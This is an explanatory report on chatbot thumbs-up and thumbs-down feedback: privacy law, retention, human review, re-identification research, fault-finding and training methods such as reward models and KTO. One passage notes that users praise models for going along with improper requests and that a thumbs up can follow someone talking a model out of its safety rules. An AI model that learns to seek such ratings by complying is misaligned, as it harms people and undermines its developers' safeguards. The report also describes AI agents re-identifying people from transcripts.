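To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful interest, the use of data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the person whose data it is must not outweigh the company's. People's reasonable expectations count in that balance. The European Data Protection Board took this approach to AI models in an opinion of December 2024. Disclosure therefore matters under this basis too. A user who has just read a notice about training can expect the company to train on the chat, while a user who switched training off and saw no notice has reason to expect that it won't.

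People can also object to a use of their data that rests on legitimate interests. The company must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Anthropic accepts objections and requests for deletion, but warns that these rights are limited and that acting on them in a training dataset is complex. One can reasonably argue that switching off training is already an objection in substance. If so, a company would need to explain why later rating a chatbot's recipe withdraws that objection.

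Google uses a setting to ask for consent before using audio from Gemini Live, its spoken chat feature, to improve its services. If the user leaves the setting off, Google does not use future recordings for this purpose "unless you choose to send Google feedback". If consent is still the legal basis for using recordings after the user presses a feedback button, pressing it must itself meet the GDPR's conditions for consent.

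The medical letter raises a further problem because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. A company relying on legitimate interests to use it also needs a ground from a separate list, such as explicit consent. A thumbs up on a recipe is unlikely to count as explicit consent to train on a diagnosis, and if the letter is the mother's, the user's click cannot give her consent.

### Who decides at work and at home

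At work, the person who presses the button may not have the authority to share what is in the chat. An employee might upload a client's contract and then rate the AI's summary of it. The employer and the client both have an interest in whether the contract is shared.

Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can use a switch called "Rate chats" to decide whether members can rate answers, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. If an owner leaves ratings on, each member can make an exception to Anthropic's rule against training on business chats.

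Anthropic's contracts make it less clear whose decision this is. Under its terms for schools, Anthropic may not train on the customer's content, but it may use feedback that the customer provides "in its sole discretion". An older version of its terms for business customers had the same two clauses. The customer is the organisation, but the person pressing the button is a teacher or an employee. An owner who has considered the "Rate chats" switch and left it on has arguably let members decide for the organisation, though that argument is weaker if the owner never knew the switch existed.

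Microsoft gives administrators finer control, with one policy for whether users can submit feedback and another for whether they can include log files and content samples, such as their exchanges with Copilot. Administrators can set different rules for different departments. Both policies are on unless an administrator turns them off. The reply to KaiStenberg's complaint suggested turning off the policy on log files and content samples.

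Microsoft's rules for United States government customers are much stricter. Whatever the administrator chooses, Microsoft collects no prompts, responses, logs or files with their feedback. By default, users can only click thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick from a list of likely problems. Microsoft evidently considers these bare ratings worth having, although it learns much less from them about what went wrong.

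Employees may not realise that their employer can read their feedback too. Microsoft lets an organisation's administrators see who sent feedback, view any content samples that do not contain Microsoft's proprietary material, and delete the feedback. An employee who rates an answer about a workplace grievance could therefore reveal the question to their employer.

Providers also take different legal roles. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. Microsoft describes itself as a processor of its customers' feedback. Mistral AI acts as controller when a business customer uses the thumbs buttons, and may train on the rated input and output, according to the text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Data Processing Addendum*. Mistral AI applies its feedback rule to every subscription plan. On the Enterprise plan,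 an employee's rating and comment can therefore allow training on an exchange that would be excluded by default.

In OpenAI's Playground, an organisation's owner must turn feedback on before users can send it. Accounts with Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data, cannot turn it on. Google does not let users with a school account, or a work account that includes Gemini Advanced, write comments or attach content to a rating.

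A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's may control whether OpenAI can train on the teenager's chats. OpenAI's feedback exception has no separate rule for these accounts. If the exception applies to them as written, a teenager who presses thumbs up can release a conversation for training even after a parent has refused.

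## How long shared transcripts are kept and who can read them

Pressing a thumbs button can lead a company to keep a chat for years instead of erasing it within days. The difference is largest for users who have opted out of having their chats used for training, because some providers delete those users' unrated chats soonest.

### Retention periods

The table compares the retention period for an ordinary chat with the maximum for a feedback record. The periods for ordinary use of Claude come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

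| Provider and setting | Ordinary chat | Feedback record |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini with Keep Activity off | 72 hours | Up to 3 years |
| Google, Gemini with Keep Activity on | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years |
| Anthropic, consumers who refuse training | 30 days | Up to 5 years |
| Anthropic, consumers who allow training | 5 years | Up to 5 years |
| Anthropic, business customers | 30 days as standard | Up to 5 years |
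| OpenAI, personal ChatGPT accounts | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No separate period given |

Rating a chat makes the maximum retention period about 60 times as long for consumers who refuse to let Anthropic train on their sessions, but does not lengthen it for those who already allow training. Anthropic also keeps transcripts sent with Claude Code's `/feedback` command for five years, but keeps those that users upload after the session survey for up to six months.

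Google's three-year retention period applies to "reviewed" feedback, and Google does not specify how long it keeps feedback that nobody has reviewed. Google also has people review some Gemini chats that users haven't rated, even when Keep Activity is off, to protect users and the public. It keeps these reviewed chats for up to three years.

OpenAI's guide to chat retention and its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, give no retention period for feedback. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it, or has already "de-identified and disassociated" it from the account. Under the policy, this last exception applies to users who let OpenAI use their content to improve its models. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI treats giving feedback as another way of allowing this use, besides having training switched on, so the exception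 probably covers rated chats too. OpenAI sets no limit on how long it keeps these de-identified copies.

Microsoft gives no retention period in its guide to Copilot feedback.

Suppose the user in the running example has refused to let their chats be used for training, writes all 40 messages on 1 January 2027 and presses thumbs up on the recipe that day. A ChatGPT user is assumed to delete the chat on 2 January as well, because ChatGPT's saved chats have no expiry date. The timeline also assumes that each company keeps the record for its full period, counted from the day of the thumbs up, and that Anthropic's 30 days apply to ordinary Claude chats as well as Claude Code.

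| Date | Without the press | With the press |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Google's 72 hours end | Google still has the chat in a feedback record |
| 31 January 2027 | Anthropic's 30 days end | Anthropic still has the chat in a feedback record |
| 1 February 2027 | OpenAI's 30 days for erasing the deleted chat end | OpenAI may still have a de-identified copy, with no published end date |
| 1 January 2030 | | Google's three years end |
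| 1 January 2032 | | Anthropic's five years end |

By 2032 the user may have forgotten the recipe, but the diagnosis in the medical letter could still be sensitive.

### Who can read the record

Google's trained reviewers include people who work for its service providers. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. In March 2025, Google promised to disconnect chats from the user's account before any reviewer saw them. Its newer wording says it does this before sending chats to service providers, which leaves open whether Google's own staff can see whose chat they are reading.

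If someone with a personal account rates an answer in Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for asking questions about a collection of documents, trained teams may read the uploads and chats that Google collects with the rating. Google rules out human review and AI training for users of Google Workspace, its office service for organisations, and of the education version, even if they rate an answer.

OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside service providers to open chats to investigate abuse, provide support, fix faults and handle legal matters. They may also open chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out of training. A thumbs up or down allows OpenAI to train on the rated conversation, but OpenAI does not specify whether it also allows these people to open an opted-out user's chat to improve its models. OpenAI logs every time someone opens a user's content.

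Drawing on leaked documents and real prompts, Cox (September 2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' messages, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

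Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live, so a reviewer could learn things about the user that aren't in the chat. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, but warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

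OpenAI's rules allow these reviewers to read the chats of anyone who has left training on, even chats without a thumb rating. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too. Constantin reports that it does so for users who turn training on, and that it removes account identifiers first. For users who allow training, pressing a thumbs button changes little about who may read the chat. It matters more for Claude users who have refused training, because sharing feedback is one of the few ways Anthropic's staff can gain access to their chats.

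Contractors for Meta have described seeing much more personal material. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarised Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who reviewed chats with Meta's AI. The workers said they had seen real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. Two of them had seen selfies that users sent to the chatbot, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see but permits access to some personal information in personalisation projects. Four interviews are too few to show how often contractors see personal information, but the workers and Meta agree that some do.

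When people use Copilot at work, their employer can also read their feedback, with their names attached. Employees can look up what they sent in Microsoft's feedback portal, unless their administrator has blocked it. Administrators of ChatGPT business accounts can access members' chats, rated or not.

### De-linked, pseudonymous and anonymous

De-linking means removing the account identifier from a transcript. European law uses two other terms, which describe how easily someone could connect the data to a person.

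- Pseudonymous data can't be attributed to a particular person without additional information, such as a list matching code numbers to names. Under the GDPR, the organisation must keep that information separately and protect it. Pseudonymous data still count as personal data in the hands of an organisation that has the list.
- Anonymous data do not relate to anyone who can be identified. The test takes in all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

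A de-linked record of the 40-message chat is neither pseudonymous nor anonymous if the medical letter still names the patient. The record could be pseudonymous if software replaced the name with "Patient 812", the company stored the key separately and securely, and nothing else in the text identified the patient. Destroying the key would make the record anonymous only if nobody could reasonably identify the patient from the remaining text.

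The same transcript can be personal data for one reader but not for another. In *EDPS v SRB*, a judgment of September 2025, the EU's highest court accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. But, as Constantin explains, the court judged the duty to inform people from the point of view of the organisation that collected the data. So OpenAI can't avoid telling European users about outside reviewers just because the reviewers don't see usernames.

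### Identifying someone from the words

With the patient's name removed, the medical letter would probably still give a date of birth, an address and the patient's sex. An early study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that a zip code, a birth date and a gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*).

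Even without the letter, the remaining messages could narrow down who the user is. Suppose the user mentions living in a town of 20,000 people and having a condition that affects one person in 5,000. About four people in the town would have it. If the user also mentions teaching at the local primary school, only one of those four may fit, even though no single message identified them.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how well a provider could match unidentified chats to users it already knows. They studied services that hide a user's identity from the provider, but a provider that holds both a de-linked feedback record and the same user's other chats is in a similar position.

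The researchers used two public collections of real conversations. After cleaning, WildChat had 172,509 conversations with OpenAI's models from 25,357 users, and SWE-Chat had 3,989 sessions with coding agents from 146 users. The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and used earlier conversations as the provider's identified history. The test then had three steps:

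1. An embedding model converted the user's side of each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists.
2. A program compared each anonymous conversation with the identified ones and picked the user who was the best match.
3. If the match was too weak, the program rejected it. This step was necessary because some of the anonymous users had no identified history to find.

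The researchers set the cut-off so that the program wrongly matched at least one conversation for no more than 10% of the users without a history. At that setting, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of the SWE-Chat users who had a history, and for up to 10% of the WildChat users. Random guessing reached no more than 5% for SWE-Chat and 1% for WildChat. The program did worse when the identified chats were older. Rewriting the messages in a uniform style, or replacing names with placeholders, hardly reduced its success.

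These rates do not carry over directly to feedback records. The SWE-Chat result rests on only about 30 users. One correct match was enough to count a user as identified, so the program had more chances with people who had many anonymous chats than it would with someone who rated a single chat. But the typical WildChat conversation contained just 45 words from the user, and the collections' creators had already filtered out the personal information they detected. A 40-message chat that includes a medical letter gives a program far more information about the user.

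Anthropic promises not to combine feedback with a user's other conversations, which would rule out this kind of matching. OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified information unless the law requires it. Neither promise would bind someone who stole the records.

An outsider has no identified chat history to compare a transcript with, but can search the web. In 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of its AI interviewing 125 scientists about their work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 transcripts to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues then drew profiles from 33 of the transcripts and gave them to AI agents that could search the web. The agents named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine correct and two wrong. In the other 22 cases, the agents refused or gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

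The researchers had no list of the participants, so they had to check the matches by hand. Scientists are also easier to find than most people, because they publish papers about the projects they describe. A patient's diagnosis is less likely to be on a public web page, although the patient may have discussed it in an online support group.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) includes a test on 1,916 ordinary ChatGPT sessions from a group of at most 12 people, with names, email addresses and file paths masked. An AI agent combined small details from across the conversations and correctly named one member of the group. This shows that masking the obvious identifiers can fail, though a single success in such a small group doesn't show how often the method would work.

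### What deletion removes

Deleting a chat may leave the feedback record in place. Google says that deleting Gemini activity does not delete chats that reviewers have already seen or the related feedback, and it keeps both for up to three years. OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats can have the same effect. Anthropic's rule on feedback does not cover what happens to the record if the user deletes the chat. Administrators can find and delete Copilot feedback more easily because it still carries the employee's name.

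Files can also outlast the chat. According to OpenAI, if the user has saved the medical letter in ChatGPT's Library, deleting the 40-message chat does not delete the letter. The user has to delete the letter separately.

OpenAI applies a training opt-out only to new conversations, so switching off training after rating a chat doesn't withdraw the transcript either. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not mention in their feedback rules whether clicking the thumb again to cancel the rating also withdraws the transcript.

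Users in Europe can ask a company to erase their personal data, but a de-linked transcript is harder to find because the company can no longer look it up by email address. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it cannot identify the person does not have to carry out the request, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

In the running example, the user could supply the patient's name, the exact wording of message 39 and the date they pressed the button, and the company might then find the record by searching its text. Details that identify the patient also help the company find the record, so careful redaction makes the record safer but harder to erase on request. Users who may want a record erased can keep the exact wording by saving a copy of the chat before deleting it. An early request may also have a better chance, because Anthropic promises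 to de-link feedback before using it and the record may stay attached to the account for a time.

Deletion has less effect once the company has trained a model on the record. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and mixes the effect of each example with the effects of many others. Erasing the medical letter from the feedback store does not undo those changes. The company can leave the letter out of the data for its next model, but the only certain way to remove its influence from the existing model is to repeat the training without it. Researchers are developing methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these methods remove every trace.

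Removing personal details before training avoids much of this problem. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets, but Privacy Filter makes known errors, so some will probably remain. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that if a company had no legal right to train on the data, European regulators could order it to erase the training dataset or the model itself, not just a transcript.

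## What developers use rated conversations for

In engineering reports and system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with new models), developers describe searching reported chats for faults and building tests from them. These accounts of particular uses are better evidence than a company's terms, which set out what it may do with a rated chat and can allow far more than it actually does.

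The same documents contain much less about training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists information from users among the model's training data, but does not distinguish rated chats from unrated ones. The clearest public example from a major chatbot is still the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for which OpenAI based a reward signal on thumb ratings.

### Finding faults

In August and early September 2025, Claude users began reporting worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the reports looked like normal variation at first but came from three separate bugs. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes and begun countering each of them by 12 September. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September and published a technical report.

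| Began | Cause | What users saw | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | Fixed in stages from 4 September |
| 25 August | A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| 25 August | A code change exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that prepares programs for those chips | Answers of uneven quality | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

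Anthropic's tests missed the decline in Claude's answers, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Engineers then needed to examine the conversations with bad answers to identify or reproduce the bugs, but Anthropic acknowledged that its privacy controls kept them from doing so. Simon Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company as saying that these controls limit engineers' access to chats, "in particular when those interactions are not reported to us as feedback".

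Besides privacy, another obstacle was that the three faults overlapped, produced different symptoms and affected different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic did not estimate how many days it lost to its access rules. It asked users to keep reporting problems with a command in Claude Code or the thumbs down button in its apps.

The first fault shows how transcripts can help when a problem is too rare to change the totals much. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the servers share work made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Suppose users give a thumbs down to 2% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones. With 0.8% of answers faulty, the overall thumbs-down rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%, which is easy to miss. With 16% faulty, it reaches 4.9%. A few transcripts of bad answers could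 have given engineers something to investigate more than three weeks before the totals changed much.

A second group of faults, in spring 2026, came from changes to the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, which affected Claude Code and two related products.

| Began | Cause | What users saw | Ended |
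|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | To shorten long waits, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Software that should have cleared old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, cleared it on every later turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
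| 16 April | A new hidden instruction limited the length of Claude's messages | Worse code | 20 April |

The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide the second fault, which had also passed code reviews and automated tests. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

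The three faults required different evidence. A complaint and a record of the effort setting would have been enough for the first, and Anthropic reversed that change after users said they preferred the higher default. The second was harder to recognise from one exchange, which would show only a forgetful answer. A timestamped record of the whole session would show that the forgetfulness began after a long break. Anthropic already had the hidden instruction that caused the third fault. It found the damage by removing lines from its instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

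Anthropic said that users of the `/feedback` command and people who posted specific, reproducible examples online allowed it to identify and fix these problems. Both groups gave more than a rating. The command sends a description of the problem along with the conversation, and people who post an example choose what to include. The case is therefore good evidence that detailed reports are useful, but weaker evidence that Anthropic needs the whole chat every time someone rates an answer.

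Users can sometimes report a fault without sharing private material by reproducing it in a new chat. Someone who suspects a chatbot ignores allergies could ask for another recipe with an invented allergy and rate that answer instead. This would not work for a fault like the second one, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

### Testing new models on flagged chats

OpenAI tests newer models on conversations in which users reported factual errors. It removes identifying details from the chats and measures how often the new model makes mistakes in the same situations. OpenAI does not say how users flagged the errors, so the test may include written reports as well as thumb ratings.

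In April 2026, OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4 on this test. But GPT-5.5's answers contained at least one error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. For example, if a model makes 10 claims per answer and gets 4% of them wrong, about 34% of its answers contain an error, assuming the errors are independent. A model that makes 13 claims per answer and gets 3% of them wrong has an error in about 33% of its answers.

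The card for GPT-5.6, published in July, added a second measure: whether the model repeats the exact error that the user flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones, especially at settings that give the model little time to think. The test also appears in two cards from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

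OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that these figures briefly became 2% and 9.4% before OpenAI changed them back. It is unclear whether the figures come from the flagged chats. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test and left out the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot judge how much of a difference between two models might be due to chance.

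OpenAI reported that a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations flagged for factual errors, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a third-party record of companies' claims.

The method of choosing chats can also favour newer models, because an earlier model made an error in every chat in the set. If two models each consistently get 5% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the first will fail every question on a test built from its own errors, while the second will fail only about 5%. A fairer comparison would use errors from a third model. OpenAI says the chats came from users of its "prior models" but does not specify which ones. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the choice of chats, particularly on the measure of repeated errors. The set is still useful for checking whether a known error has gone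 away.

To run such a test, a developer needs everything the earlier model had when it wrote the flagged answer, including files and search results. Otherwise the new model would be answering a different question. The developer also needs the flagged answer and needs to know which claim in it was wrong. A thumbs down alone does not identify the claim, but a comment or the user's next message might. The developer does not need the user's name or email address.

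Removing personal details can interfere with grading. In a separate GPT-5.5 test on ordinary chats, OpenAI found more made-up facts than with the previous model, but suspected that its software for removing identifying details had caused some false alarms. For example, if the software removes a date from the medical letter, a grader might conclude that the model invented the date in its answer. The same problem could affect flagged chats.

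OpenAI also builds tests from chats that nobody has flagged. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took a broadly representative set of de-identified conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of the model's answers might violate its harassment policy. Flagged chats overrepresent difficult cases, so they cannot provide an estimate like this, and OpenAI warns against treating their error rates as typical of normal use. Their advantage is that they contain many more factual errors than a random sample of the same size.

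### Turning a thumb into a score

To train on thumb ratings, a developer can build a reward model that works as a classifier, a program that predicts which of two labels an example has. Its output, p, is the predicted chance that the user pressed thumbs up. The developer then measures how far the prediction was from the actual rating, using a formula called a loss:

L = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

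Here s is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and log is the natural logarithm. A lower loss means a better prediction. When the user pressed thumbs up, the second half of the formula is zero, so the loss is −log p.

Suppose the reward model initially gives the recipe in message 40 a 0.5 chance of a thumbs up. The user pressed thumbs up, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make this rating more likely. If p rises to 0.73, the loss falls to 0.31. If the user had pressed thumbs down, a prediction of 0.73 would have produced a loss of 1.31, and training would have pushed p down. In practice, a single rating usually moves the prediction much less, and the program averages the adjustments over many examples.

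Classifiers of this kind usually produce a raw score, r, and convert it to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 1 gives 0.73. Each rating pushes the raw score in proportion to s − p, which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.27 as the prediction for the recipe improves. Ratings that the model predicts badly therefore have the most influence on training.

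A reward model can have a low loss without having learned to recognise good answers. If 90% of ratings are thumbs up, a model that predicts 0.9 for every conversation, regardless of its content, has an average loss of about 0.33. Developers have to check how much better than this their reward model does, and whether it can distinguish good from bad answers to similar requests.

Training a reward model requires the context, the rated answer and the rating. Messages written after the rated answer should stay out of the model's input, because they will not exist when it scores a new answer. A developer might still use them before training, for example to discard a rating that the user later took back.

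### Learning from single ratings with KTO

Many methods for training chatbots need pairs of answers to the same message, with a record of which one people preferred, but a thumb rating covers only one answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, can learn from individual answers labelled good or bad. It trains the chatbot without a separate reward model.

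KTO uses a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage of training as its reference. For each rated answer, the method works as follows:

1. The program calculates how likely the current model is to write that answer in that context, and how likely the frozen copy is to do so. The logarithm of the first probability divided by the second is r, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
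2. It estimates z, the average amount by which the model has moved away from the copy. This is the reference point.
3. For a thumbs up, the loss is w₁[1 − σ(β(r − z))]. For a thumbs down, it is w₀[1 − σ(β(z − r))]. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly the benefit of further change levels off, and w₁ and w₀ are weights for the two kinds of rating.

In a simple case, both weights and β are 1 and z is 0. At the start, the model and its copy are equally likely to write the recipe, so r is 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the recipe's probability, the loss falls to 0.33, and a second doubling lowers it to 0.2. The second doubling reduces the loss by less, which limits how much training changes the model to fit one rating. For an answer with a thumbs down, halving its probability lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.33.

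Developers can weight thumbs up and thumbs down differently when one is much more common. If users press thumbs up nine times as often as thumbs down, the developer can give each thumbs down more weight so that the complaints still have an effect.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed methods that need pairs of answers on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They got most of their labels by splitting existing pairs into one good and one bad answer. The method can therefore work without keeping the pairs together, but real thumb ratings are messier because each user chooses which answers to rate and why.

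Training with KTO requires the exact answer and the full context in which the model wrote it. Suppose the medical letter mentions a nut allergy and the model writes a nut-free recipe. If the developer removes the letter to protect the user's privacy, nothing in the context explains why the recipe has no nuts. Training on the thumbs up could then make the model slightly more likely to give nut-free recipes to people who have no allergy. The developer could avoid this by replacing the letter with a short note that mentions the allergy but not the diagnosis.

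### Keeping only the best answers

In rejection sampling, a developer has the model write several new answers to the same context, scores them, and keeps only the highest-scoring ones as training examples. For the recipe request in message 39, the model might write four recipes that the reward model scores at 0.31, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.73. The developer would discard the first three and fine-tune the model on the fourth.

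Generating more answers increases the chance of getting a very good one. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being excellent, a set of eight will include at least one excellent answer about 57% of the time. The extra answers help only if the reward model's scores are reliable, because the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer even when its score is wrong.

According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta uses predictions of thumbs up in production as one of the scores for ranking answers, but found them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

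Rejection sampling uses the transcript in two ways. The rating and the rated answer help to train the reward model, and the earlier messages then serve as a prompt for new answers. If a user rates a recipe in a chat that already contains a medical letter, the original recipe doesn't have to appear in the final training data, but the letter could, because it is part of the context for every new recipe. Prompts don't need ratings, so a developer can also take them from unrated chats whose users allow training, or pay people to write them.

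### Using the user's own words

A thumb rating reduces the user's opinion to one of two values. Some recent methods use written feedback instead, which can explain what was wrong. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), researchers trained a model to produce answers that match a given piece of feedback. They then gave the model positive feedback in advance and asked it to write an answer that would deserve it. The researchers collected feedback on these new answers and used it for further training.

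The comment box on a chatbot's feedback form would be a natural source of data for such a method. "Good recipe, but too much salt" contains both praise and a correction, but a thumbs up would record only the praise. The developer would need the comment as well as the context and the answer. Most of the work would be collecting enough comments, since users can press a thumb button without commenting.

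Other researchers look for feedback in the conversation itself. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction that comes from what users write or do next, without a request for a rating. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used a language model to search full conversations for feedback that users had written while chatting. The researchers then tried to improve the answers with two kinds of instructions, one that included the user's feedback and one that relied only on the conversation, and checked whether the revised answers had fixed the problem. From this comparison, they concluded that users supply information that a model could not have worked out by rereading the chat.

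A method that uses ordinary replies has to decide which ones count as feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small model that learns from user feedback while it works. In its scoring system, a language model first judges whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort do not count. If the verdict is clear, the system scores the answer 100, 80, 20 or 0. In some of the experiments, another AI model played the user, so those results may not carry over to real people, whose reactions could be harder to classify.

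Learning from implicit feedback, such as a user's next reply, changes which parts of the transcript matter. If a user replies to a recipe with "That has walnuts in it, and I told you I'm allergic", the developer needs that reply to learn what went wrong and the earlier messages to check whether the user had mentioned the allergy. A reward model based on thumbs ratings could treat the same failure as a single thumbs down, if the user pressed the button. Implicit feedback doesn't require a button press, so a company can collect it from any chat it is allowed to use for training.

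## Why a rating is hard to interpret without the conversation

A thumb rating carries at most one bit of information, and often less, about an answer whose quality depends on what the user asked. If 90% of ratings are thumbs up, a developer can usually guess the next one, so each rating adds only about 0.47 bits on average. The developer also has to work out what each thumbs down was about.

Take the answer "Bake it for 40 minutes at 180 °C". In each of these four conversations, the user gives it a thumbs down.

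| What came before | What the thumbs down means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked how long to bake thin fish fillets, which need about 15 minutes | The answer is wrong | Correct the cooking time |
| The user asked for the whole method, starting with the onions | The answer is too short | Make the model follow such requests more fully |
| The user asked whether a raw lasagne could be ready in 20 minutes, when guests arrive | The answer is right but unwelcome | Leave the answer alone |
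| The model had suggested a walnut sauce despite the user's allergy, and the user is still angry | An earlier answer was dangerous | Find out why the model ignored the allergy |

A developer who sees only the answer and the rating cannot tell these cases apart. Training the model to avoid the answer would make it less accurate about lasagne and do nothing about the walnuts.

A thumbs up can be just as ambiguous. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users in public logs of real chats tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests, and that the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. A thumbs up on an answer that begins "Sure, here are the steps" might therefore come from someone happy with a recipe or from someone who has just talked the model out of its safety rules.

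Users don't always agree on what they are rating. Frik, Bernd and colleagues tested a prototype feedback tool with 13 eBay buyers and sellers (*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, 2026). Even when the screen showed a single AI-generated item, some participants thought the thumbs referred to that item and others to the whole feature. Interpretations varied more when a feature produced both text and a list of products.

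A list of reasons to choose from helps only partly. eBay staff who reviewed existing feedback forms for the same study found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Many of the 13 participants expected the company to receive the interaction that led to the problem, and some saw little need to attach a screenshot because they assumed the session record would provide the context. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this assumption is, but anyone who makes it will leave out details that a developer without the transcript would need.

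### How the total can change when the model does not

Developers can average out some of the noise by collecting many ratings, but the average still depends on the mix of conversations. The overall thumbs-down rate for an answer is:

D = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Each q is the share of ratings from one kind of context, and each d is the thumbs-down rate in that context. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives the 40-minute answer to two groups of users asking about lasagne. People in a hurry give it a thumbs down 80% of the time, and people planning ahead do so 10% of the time. If each group supplies half of the ratings, the overall thumbs-down rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. At the weekend, when only 20% of the ratings come from people in a hurry, the rate almost halves to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, although the model and its answer are the same.

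The developer can't work out each group's rate from the total either. If the two groups have equal shares, an overall rate of 45% could also mean that both dislike the answer 45% of the time, or that one dislikes it 90% of the time and the other never does.

A better model can even look worse. Suppose an update lowers the two rates to 70% and 5%, but people in a hurry again supply half of the ratings. The overall rate is then 37.5%, up from 24% the weekend before the update. Using the weekend's shares for both versions gives a fairer comparison, in which the rate falls from 24% to 18%.

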